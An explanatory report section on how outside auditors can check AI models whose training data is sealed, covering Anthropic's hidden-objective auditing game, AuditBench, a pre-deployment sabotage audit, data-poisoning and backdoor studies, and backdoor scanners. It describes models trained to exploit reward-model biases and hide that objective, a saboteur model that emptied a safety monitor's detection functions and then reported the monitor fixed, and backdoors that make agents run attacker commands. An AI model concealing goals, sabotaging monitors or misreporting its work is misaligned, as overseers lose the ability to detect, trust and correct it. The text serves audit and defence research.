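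The Trusted Computing Group accepts that auditing every piece of software is impossible and suggests spreading the work. One accredited audit of a vendor's software could serve all of that vendor's customers. Vendors could also publish the software they deploy for anyone to inspect, and record each release in a transparency log, a public record that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Entries usually feed into a chain or tree of hashes, so anyone who has saved an earlier state of the log can tell if its operator changes old entries. The group points out that a log can't guarantee that anybody inspected the software. But it does stop a vendor from deploying a malicious version and hiding the fact later. It also makes it hard to show an auditor one version and give customers another, provided customers refuse software that isn't in the log.

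A log can hold attestation reports as well as software. Atlas, a research system that the PAL\*M and AIBoMGen papers both describe, uses TDX to record the steps of a model's development in such a log. This would help because a developer might make twenty attested training runs and show the auditor only the one that looks best, and no single report can reveal that. If the developer has to log each run when it starts, the auditor can see the other nineteen and ask about them. The log would still not include a run that the developer made on an ordinary server and never recorded. To catch that, somebody has to check that the hash of the model customers are using appears in the log.

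## Looking for a hidden objective with and without the training data

An attestation report can tie a model to the file it was trained on, but it doesn't show what the model learned to pursue. If the developer seals the data, an auditor has to work that out from the model alone. The most direct evidence of how much harder this is comes from a game that Anthropic reported in March 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how they trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the training data succeeded within hours. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it never found the objective. Sealing the data probably makes an auditor's work much harder, but the game had too few teams, and too convenient a secret, to show how much harder.

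### A model that plays to its graders

Reward models stand in for human judges during training, and they make mistakes that a chat model could learn to exploit if it knew about them. Marks and colleagues deliberately created this situation, starting from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 errors, which they call biases. For example, reward models supposedly score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and answers lower if they tell users to see a doctor. The researchers had a language model write paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that treated the biases as established facts, then trained Haiku on them. Some of the documents cited an imaginary Oxford study.

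At that point the model had information about the biases but did not yet exploit them. The next stages of training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52, including a supposed bias against any answer saying that faulty reward models might affect a model's behavior. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective in response to prompts designed to draw it out.

They held back the other five biases as a test. The model showed these five far more often than before the training, which would not be expected if it had only learned 47 separate habits. It also adopted biases it had just read about. In one test, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models score code blocks highly, and asked about a different article, on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in a code block. Articles about the preferences of other groups,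 such as mathematicians, had less effect. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even where users wouldn't want it.

### How the four teams searched

The organizers planned to give the teams about three days and told them that the model might have concerning behaviors. Each team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list any related behaviors. To win, a team had to trace the habit to reward-model biases and name more than 90% of those biases. The habit was one of the five held-back biases, so the later training stages contained no examples of it.

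Three teams received the weights and a large sample of the training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of general text, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 examples from reinforcement learning, the stage that used the simulated reward model. The documents about biases made up 0.01% of the general text, or roughly 450 sequences. Someone reading the general text at random would need to read about 10,000 sequences on average to find one of these documents, which would take about four weeks of full-time work at a minute per sequence.

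The times below run until each team discovered the biases, except for Team 4, which never did. "Serial hours" counts the time when at least one member was working.

| Team | Access | What led it to the biases | Serial hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and weights | An interpretability tool | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Data and weights | Chatting, then the same tool | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Data and weights, but no use of that tool | Prompting, then searching the data | 6 | 10 |
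| 4 | Prompts only | Never found them | over 14 | over 70 |

The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training passages that activate it most, so in this game the tool relied on the data as well as the weights. Team 1's winning researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which features became active. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that led to the documents about reward models.

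Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler method would have worked. They used the same sentence as a search query and had a small, freely available language model rank the training texts by similarity of meaning. One of the planted documents ranked 20th. This search didn't involve the audited model, but it did depend on someone choosing a good query. Keyword searches for particular biases mostly failed.

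Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. It found a feature that became active at these abrupt changes of subject and then examined similar features. One of those led the team to 44 fine-tuning examples from which the organisers had forgotten to remove the tags of a hidden scratchpad. The team used such a tag in a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack revealed more behaviors, and when the team listed them all in one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

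Team 3 had the weights but never used them. It also relied on prefill attacks, starting the model's answer with a private note about what not to mention. Across hundreds of samples, reward models and an Oxford study came up repeatedly. Before the team had searched the data for those terms, someone noticed an invented person called Carlos Mendoza in a reinforcement learning example, searched for the name, and happened to find a planted document that mentioned a different Carlos Mendoza. The language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names. A real audit is unlikely to offer such a shortcut, but the team was already planning to search for "reward model" and "Oxford study", and either term would have brought up the documents.

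All three teams had to find a clue by examining the model before the data became useful. An AI agent that later won the game also examined the model first. In the run log Anthropic released, the agent spends its first 100 turns testing the model and cataloguing its behaviors, and starts searching the training data at turn 126.

Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, noticed a lot of strange behavior. When the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the answers averaged 8.5. But the team never explained the poems and named fewer than 15% of the behaviors. Marks and colleagues think it had too many possible explanations to choose from. For example, someone might simply have trained the model on examples of each habit. With the fine-tuning data, the team could often have ruled that out, because the data looked like ordinary chat and lacked examples of some of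 the habits.

### How much of the difference came from the data

Team 4 put in more than 70 researcher-hours, against 42.5 for the other three teams combined, so lack of effort doesn't explain its failure. But it also lacked the weights, and its members may have had less practice with Anthropic's models. Team 3 is the most useful comparison because it also worked without the weights. However, the two teams differed in both data and people, and with only one team on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the people.

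The other teams' results add less evidence than they seem to. Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. One member in New York solved the game before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up, so the organisers split the team to let the rest carry on. Even if access to the data had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would have been a one in four chance that it was the team without the data.

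Marks and colleagues are also confident that Team 4 could have won in principle. When asked directly about the Oxford study, the model describes it and can list all 52 biases. Team 3 had learned of the study by prompting alone, and 11% of the answers to one of its prefills mentioned reward models or training on human feedback. The organisers later tried raw text about "the assistant" in the third person, without the usual chat format, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information. One good question could therefore have given Team 4 the answer, though that question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

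A bigger problem for the inference is that the training documents stated the secret outright. Real objectives may come from many small influences, with no document that states the objective. Suppose human raters compare 50,000 pairs of answers and choose the more flattering one 55% of the time. A model trained on their choices may learn to flatter, even though each choice looks reasonable and a search would find no document about flattery. An auditor with the data could measure the 55%, but would have to suspect flattery first. Marks and colleagues expect keyword searches to be of little use on real pretraining data.

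The same change would probably hurt auditors without data too. The game's model could describe the biases partly because it was trained on descriptions of them, and a model without that training might produce nothing useful, however well auditors prompted it. So auditors with data would probably find the answer more slowly in a real audit than in the game, and auditors without data may not get as close as Team 4 did.

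Even the teams with data did not get all of it. The organisers left out the reinforcement learning examples that taught concealment and supplied only the highest-scoring quarter of the rest. A real developer could make a similar selection without disclosing it. An attestation would help here, because a signed hash of the complete set wouldn't match a hash of the part the auditor received.

### An audit that worked from behavior alone

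Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a more encouraging result for auditors without the training data. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems and trained three copies to sabotage work at the company. Two other models served as harmless comparisons. Petri, an automated auditor, then ran test conversations with the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

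He got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Some of the evidence was blatant. In one transcript, the model was told to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It changed the monitor's detection functions to return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

Petri's own summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the flags were lost in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other erratic behavior. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. His task was harder because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The scores alone would have been enough to distinguish the saboteurs from the released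 Sonnet 4.5.

In other ways Bowman's task was much easier than Team 4's. He knew he was looking for sabotage, whereas Team 4 had to work out what kind of objective the model had. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Bowman could read that reasoning, which developers seldom show to outsiders. Treutlein and colleagues expect the task to be much harder with models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or that behave well whenever they recognise a test.

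The audit suggests that an outsider with enough transcripts, and time to read the worst of them, can catch a model that misbehaves openly. Such an audit is useful because a developer can offer this kind of access without unsealing any data. But it provides little evidence about whether an outsider could catch a model with a hidden objective, like the one in the 2025 game.

### Better concealment, and what the weights add

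A later version of the game's model is harder to get to reveal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using the same planted documents and more thorough training in concealment. Before the concealment training, an automated questioner readily got the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards it almost never succeeded, even when it knew the secret or could use prefills. The third-person trick, which had worked 11.4% of the time on the original model, also stopped working. If Team 4 had faced this model, it would be harder to argue that they could have found the objective by asking the right question.

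The weights still contained a clue. Using an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason. The feature was also active on the planted documents, but it responded to chemistry and to technology in general too, so an auditor with only the weights might not have understood it. The researchers did not run an auditing game with this model and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

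*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly how much access to the weights helps an auditor. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or making up citations. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various sets of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behavior. One correct guess counted as a success.

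With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and didn't need the weights. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made the investigator slightly worse on the models with the stronger concealment training. One of these tools, meant to make a model more honest, often led the model to admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

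A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might get more out of the weights. Newer results are mixed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. But Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes introspection adapters, a method from April 2026 that trains a model to report behaviors it learned in fine-tuning.

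Another approach is to train a second model on the suspect model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained fresh copies of the original Llama on answers that 14 of the *AuditBench* models gave to everyday questions. The copies seemed to pick up the hidden behavior more readily than the habit of concealing it. When asked the most direct questions, the copies revealed it up to 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the *AuditBench* models. The gain largely disappeared when the second model had a different origin from the suspect model. An outsider therefore couldn't use this method on a closed model unless the developer supplied an earlier version of it.

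*AuditBench* never gives its investigator the training data, so it doesn't measure how much sealing the data would hinder an audit. The closest measurement comes from a related problem, detecting customers who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI auditor different tools and compared its detection rates at a false alarm rate of about one in a hundred. The auditor caught almost none of the attacks when it could only query the models, nearly a quarter when it had only the data, and more than half when it had all the tools. It often learned from the data how to query the model, for example by finding a code in which the model would answer harmful requests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found a similar contrast for models with a planted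 loyalty to one politician. Questioning exposed the loyalty only if the auditor already knew the politician's name, while an AI monitor could pick out the planted examples in the data.

These experiments cover more models than the 2025 game did, and data helped in them too. But somebody planted the material in these experiments as well, so none of them tests an objective that arose by accident from thousands of ordinary examples.

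### What a clean result rules out

An auditor who finds nothing has to decide how much that means. Suppose the auditor gives a model a 10% chance of having a hidden behavior, and uses a method that finds such behaviors with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9].

At *AuditBench*'s best success rate, 58%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 4.5%. At the tools' average success rate of 22.2% on its hardest group of models, the chance falls only to about 8%, so a regulator would get little reassurance in either case.

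Real methods raise false alarms, but neither the 2025 game nor *AuditBench* measures them, because every model in them had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a contest about models that deliberately underperform on tests, had stricter rules, under which a team lost if it rated any innocent model more than 50% likely to be underperforming on purpose. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, prompting alone could not identify the underperformers.

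Even a model's apparent admission of a hidden objective may be false. Prasanna and colleagues found that a Llama model with no planted behavior sometimes made up a goal, such as keeping users engaged, when pressed to name one. Training data could help an auditor tell a real objective from an invented one.

The table shows what an auditor can rule out at each level of access when a careful search finds nothing. It excludes backdoors, which can remain inactive through any number of ordinary tests.

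| Access | What a clean result can rule out | What remains possible | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Behavior that appears often in the situations tested | An objective that the model conceals | Team 4; *AuditBench* |
| Prompts, prefills, the model's reasoning and thousands of transcripts | Open sabotage, with fair confidence, if a person reads the worst transcripts | Concealed or subtle sabotage; good behavior only during tests | The January 2026 audit |
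| Prompts and weights, without data | Slightly more than prompts alone, and only for some kinds of model | Most concealed objectives | *AuditBench*; the replication |
| Prompts and data, without weights | Documents that state the objective, if the auditor has a clue to search with; direct training on examples of a habit | An objective built from many small influences; anything missing from the data supplied | Team 3 |
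| Prompts, data and weights | The same, with a second way to find the clue | The same | Teams 1 and 2 |

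## Poisoned data and backdoors when only the finished model can be tested

An enclave trains on whatever data the developer loads into it. Suppose a stranger posts 250 poisoned documents on the web, and a developer's crawler collects them along with 100 million others. The trained model has a backdoor, but the attestation is still valid because the hashes only identify which documents went in.

The developer may know no more about any poisoning than the auditor does, but can search the training data for it. An auditor who receives only the finished model has to activate the backdoor, or find traces of it in the weights, without knowing the trigger or whether a backdoor exists. The model in Anthropic's auditing game behaved oddly in ordinary conversation, but a backdoored model can behave normally whenever its trigger is absent.

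### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controls, such as 0.1%. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an impractical amount of text for an attacker to supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every setting three times,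 training 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250, whatever the model's size. This held even though the 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training text. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means visibly worse text, and the successful attacks ended with rises of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

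Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that this number is only roughly constant. It describes models trained to answer Michael, and nobody else, in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. In some settings clean examples strengthened the poison's effect, and in others too many of them weakened it again. An auditor therefore can't apply a safe number from one study to another dataset.

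Producing gibberish is also among the simplest behaviors an attacker could want. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the 2025 study that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code. The study also did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned (about 500,000 documents), and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. Given 32 tries at each test prompt containing the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter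 agent ran the command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran it. With a different trigger that was less effective to begin with, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents lowered the largest agent's rate from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run. Planting a harmful action reliably thus seems to take far more than 250 documents, at least in models this small.

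In these tests the larger models kept more of the poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a different kind of poison, which used public comments to shift which of two entities a model preferred. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Post-training may remove a mild preference more easily than a rule tied to a trigger, but two studies with such different set-ups aren't enough to establish that. An auditor can't assume that post-training on clean data has removed the poison's effect.

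### What a sample of the data would catch

An auditor with access to the data could read a random sample of it. If a fraction *p* of the records is poisoned, a sample of *n* records contains at least one poisoned record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a probability of 95%, *n* is about 3/*p*. The auditor needs about 30,000 records if one in 10,000 is poisoned, and about 1.2 million if 250 documents in 100 million are. The reading times below assume one minute per record and 2,000 working hours a year. The first row is the bank's fine-tuning file from the earlier example, and the last is a corpus of roughly 10 trillion tokens, at an average of 1,000 tokens per document.

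| Poisoned records | All records | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50,000 | about 750 | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 million | about 30,000 | 3 months |
| 250 | 100 million | about 1.2 million | 10 years |
| 250 | 10 billion | about 120 million | 1,000 years |

Sampling works well for the bank but badly for anyone who trains on the web. If an attacker needs only 250 poisoned documents however large the corpus is, the auditor always has to sample about 1.2% of it, so the auditor's work grows with the corpus.

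An auditor who draws a poisoned record may also fail to recognize it. A page that ends in gibberish could pass for one of the web's many broken pages, and some of the poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment read like routine technical writing. If the auditor recognizes only one poisoned record in ten, every sample in the table has to be ten times larger.

A language model could read the whole corpus instead. Suppose the corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the model catches half of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. It would return 125 poisoned documents among about 10,000 false alarms, and one person could read them all in about a month. An auditor who only wants to know whether the data is poisoned needs to confirm one poisoned document, and can then search for others like it. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to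 catch nearly all the poison, which is true if the aim is to keep it out of the model.

Anthropic makes a related argument that poisoning somewhat favors defenders. The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and can't change them once the defender starts inspecting the dataset and the model. An outside auditor who can't inspect the dataset loses much of this advantage.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

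Without the data, an auditor who tests inputs blindly has almost no chance of setting off the backdoor, because there are too many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 3 × 10²² different triggers of five tokens. A cleverer search might succeed, since real backdoors leave traces. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient search will find.

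The theorem concerns classifiers that give one of two answers, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. An honest trainer runs an agreed procedure and returns a classifier *h*. A dishonest trainer runs a different procedure, returns *h̃*, and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter any application very slightly so that *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The trainer could then sell approvals to people the bank would have refused.

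"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any test that takes a classifier and returns a verdict in a reasonable time, formally a time polynomial in the size of the classifier. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D,

|Pr[D(*h̃*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(*h*) = "backdoored"]|

is negligible. The test accuses an honest classifier about as often as a backdoored one, so its verdict is worthless. A test with unlimited time might do better, but nobody could run it.

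The strength of the result depends on what the auditor can see. If the auditor can only send inputs and read answers, the theorem covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The auditor can't find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, so accuracy tests and benchmarks would give the same results for both.

The other result covers an auditor who has the weights and even the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model, those built on a method called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices or about finding a hidden cluster in a random network. Computer scientists widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

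Neither result shows that large language models in use today contain such backdoors. The proof for an auditor with the weights doesn't cover the way developers train these models. It also has little bearing on a stranger who posts poisoned documents on the web, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that poisoned data would usually leave statistical traces in the model. The proof is most relevant when the auditor distrusts the developer, or a contractor who trained the model for the developer.

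An attestation can help rule out backdoors that no test of the finished model could find. In the proofs that give the auditor the weights, the dishonest trainer plants such a backdoor by running the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers. An attestation that covers just the data and the code would miss this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they were drawn properly, or that several servers generate them jointly. A training program follows the first suggestion if it derives its seed from the auditor's challenge, the remedy described earlier for choosing the order of the data. This would prevent the trainer from planting a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers.

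### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An auditor may not need to find a backdoor if the company using the model can make the backdoor harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 1,000 but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. A user wants 700 + 200 and suspects that somebody has corrupted the answer to that particular question. The user picks a random number, such as 350, and asks for 700 + 350, which is 50 modulo 1,000. The user then asks for 200 − 350, which is 850, and finally for 50 + 850, which gives the answer, 900, without asking the suspect question. Any of the three replies might be wrong, so the user repeats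 the process with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralize backdoors in machine learning models, including undetectable ones. The methods need only the model's answers, so they would work on a model whose weights stay sealed. However, the correct answers must lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The researchers also proved that no such method can work without some assumption about the task. A credit score might be close to a linear function of income and debt. Nobody has found a comparable structure in good answers to open-ended questions, so these proofs do not yet protect chatbot users.

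In a 2024 paper, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu treated the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender who can see inside the model. They also found that defense is possible for some classes of function and impossible for others.

Practical attempts to remove backdoors have no such guarantees. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Hubinger, found that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and that one kind of training made them harder to detect. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied backdoors for several years in a program called TrojAI. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), calls complete removal an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

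### How well scanners do in practice

TrojAI's teams mostly looked for backdoors after training and without the training data, as an auditor outside an enclave would have to. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights. This was fast and worked best when the team had reference models for comparison, but it became less effective as models grew. Others searched for an input that would trigger the backdoor, which took far more computing but was arguably more successful. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

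The program also found that models pick up accidental shortcuts that work much like planted triggers. An image model might learn to detect a cow wherever there is grass. Such weaknesses are worth fixing, but a scanner that finds one can't show whether anyone planted it.

Less than two weeks after that report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that did better on language models than the report's conclusion would suggest. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text under 510 different settings. It then collects strings that keep recurring in the output and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question and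 produce more predictable output that differs from its usual answer. The scanner flags the model if one of the best candidate triggers changes the answers enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, though. By the sampling formula above, a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code, one of them through a string that looked nothing like the real trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier.

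The scanner needs the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with ICLScan, a published method that only needs to query the model. On 36 of the models used to test the scanner, the rates they report for ICLScan work out to 13 detections, against 31 for the scanner, even though they had to tell ICLScan exactly what behavior to look for.

The scanner's main weakness is its reliance on memorized examples and fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports only weak evidence of memorization in a different backdoored model. An attacker could also use a trigger that varies or depends on context. The scanner works by making a model repeat its training data, including clean examples. This could expose some of the records that the owners used an enclave to protect, so they might reasonably want a say in who runs the scanner.

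In July 2026, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of tests, using about 800 models built with backdoors and ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The simplest method tried about 24,000 single tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the behavior. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 test settings.

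That overstates what an auditor could do, because the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain any given token less than one time in five. An auditor with more resources could try all 128,000, but there are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers. Search methods guided by the model's gradients are meant to get around this problem, but they never found the planted trigger. They found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

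Such strings are a problem for the simple method too. On one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens produced the suspect behavior, so the trigger's top ranking was meaningless. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false triggers by measuring how each string affects the link between the model's weights and the behavior. They also found that backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10%, but they measured the shift against a matched clean model, which their auditor wouldn't have.

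How easily an auditor can find a trigger also depends on what kind it is. A backdoor tied to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which gives an auditor more chances to find it by accident. Another backdoor made the model speak badly of one person whenever that person came up. It had no special string to find, so an auditor would have had to suspect that person first. Lamerton and Roger's audits of a planted political loyalty met the same difficulty.

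Some researchers try to detect backdoors from a model's weights without running the model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes several earlier detectors that do this, some of which need labeled examples of poisoned models. One of them, TRACE, reached an average AUROC of 0.72, which means it would rate a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

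*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that needs no poisoned examples and can rank one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. But when Khilar tested it against an attacker who had adapted to the method, it recovered the trigger from none of 16 models. The adapted attacker's backdoors still worked every time in the eight models checked for this.

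This last result should worry an auditor more than the average detection rates, because most of the models in these tests came from researchers who weren't trying to evade the scanner. A clean scan is therefore fairly good evidence against a crude backdoor with a fixed trigger, but much weaker evidence against one planted by a developer who knows which scanner the auditor will use. Testing only for capability gives no evidence about whether a model was poisoned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

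### Training data that looks harmless

Access to the dataset would not always solve the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, and began its answers with puns about purring. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

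An auditor who read all of those sequences would have seen only numbers. The sampling formula doesn't help here because no record is recognizably poisoned. The same method might also transmit a more harmful trait than a fondness for cats.

The cause is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the lighter fine-tuning method. If that is right, a developer could reduce the risk by fine-tuning all the weights instead. But LoRA is popular because it takes less compute, and all the attested fine-tuning runs in the PAL\*M experiments used it.

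Triggers can also be missing from the training data. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned to respond to a particular prompt that never appeared in its training text. Even an auditor who knew the trigger would not find it by searching the data.

When a model wrote the training data, knowing which model it was may help an auditor more than reading the data. A developer could also attest the generation step, linking the hash of the dataset to the hash of the model that produced it. The auditor could then question that model about its preferences, which is easier than looking for them in a list of numbers.

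## Clean rooms and joint training where no party sees all the data

In joint training, several owners contribute records that they are not allowed to show to one another or to the developer, so nobody can search the whole dataset for poisoned data, as a developer could if it trained on its own data. An enclave makes such projects possible, but it also keeps most of the people who might have noticed a bad record from seeing it.

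### A joint training job, step by step

Suppose three hospitals want a model that detects tumors in scans, and a startup offers to train it. The hospitals are not allowed to show their patients' scans to anyone else, and the startup wants to keep its code secret. Together the hospitals have 60,000 scans. Someone at one hospital has attached the wrong diagnosis to 300 of them, through carelessness or malice.

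The hospitals and the startup rent an enclave. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key and uploads them. The startup loads its training program into the enclave, and each hospital checks the attestation report before sending its key. The program decrypts the scans, trains the model and passes it to whoever the contract names. The table compares this with the same project on a shared server where everyone has an account.

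| Step | Who could notice a problem on the shared server | Who can notice it with the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals upload their scans | Anyone who opened the files and saw a wrong diagnosis | Only the hospital that supplied the file |
| The startup supplies its code | Anyone who read the code | Anyone to whom the startup shows the code |
| Hospitals release their keys | No such step | Each hospital, if the report shows a different program from the one it approved |
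| The program trains the model | An engineer who looked up the scans behind an odd result | Whoever receives the logs, which contain only what the program writes to them |
| The model leaves | Anyone who tested it, and could then go back to the scans | The agreed recipients, who can test it but can't look up the scans |

The enclave makes it easier to catch altered code. On the shared server, the startup could show the hospitals one program and then run another. With attestation, the hospitals can see that the second program's hash is different and withhold their keys. Someone they trust still has to read the version they approve.

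Bad records are harder to catch in an enclave than on a shared server. The enclave can check that each file came from one of the three hospitals and that nobody changed it in transit, which keeps outsiders from adding poisoned data, but it can't tell whether a hospital's own labels are wrong. On a shared server, someone puzzled by a result could have compared the scans with their labels, though perhaps nobody would have. With the enclave, only staff at the hospital that made the mistake can make that comparison.

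### What commercial clean rooms show their users

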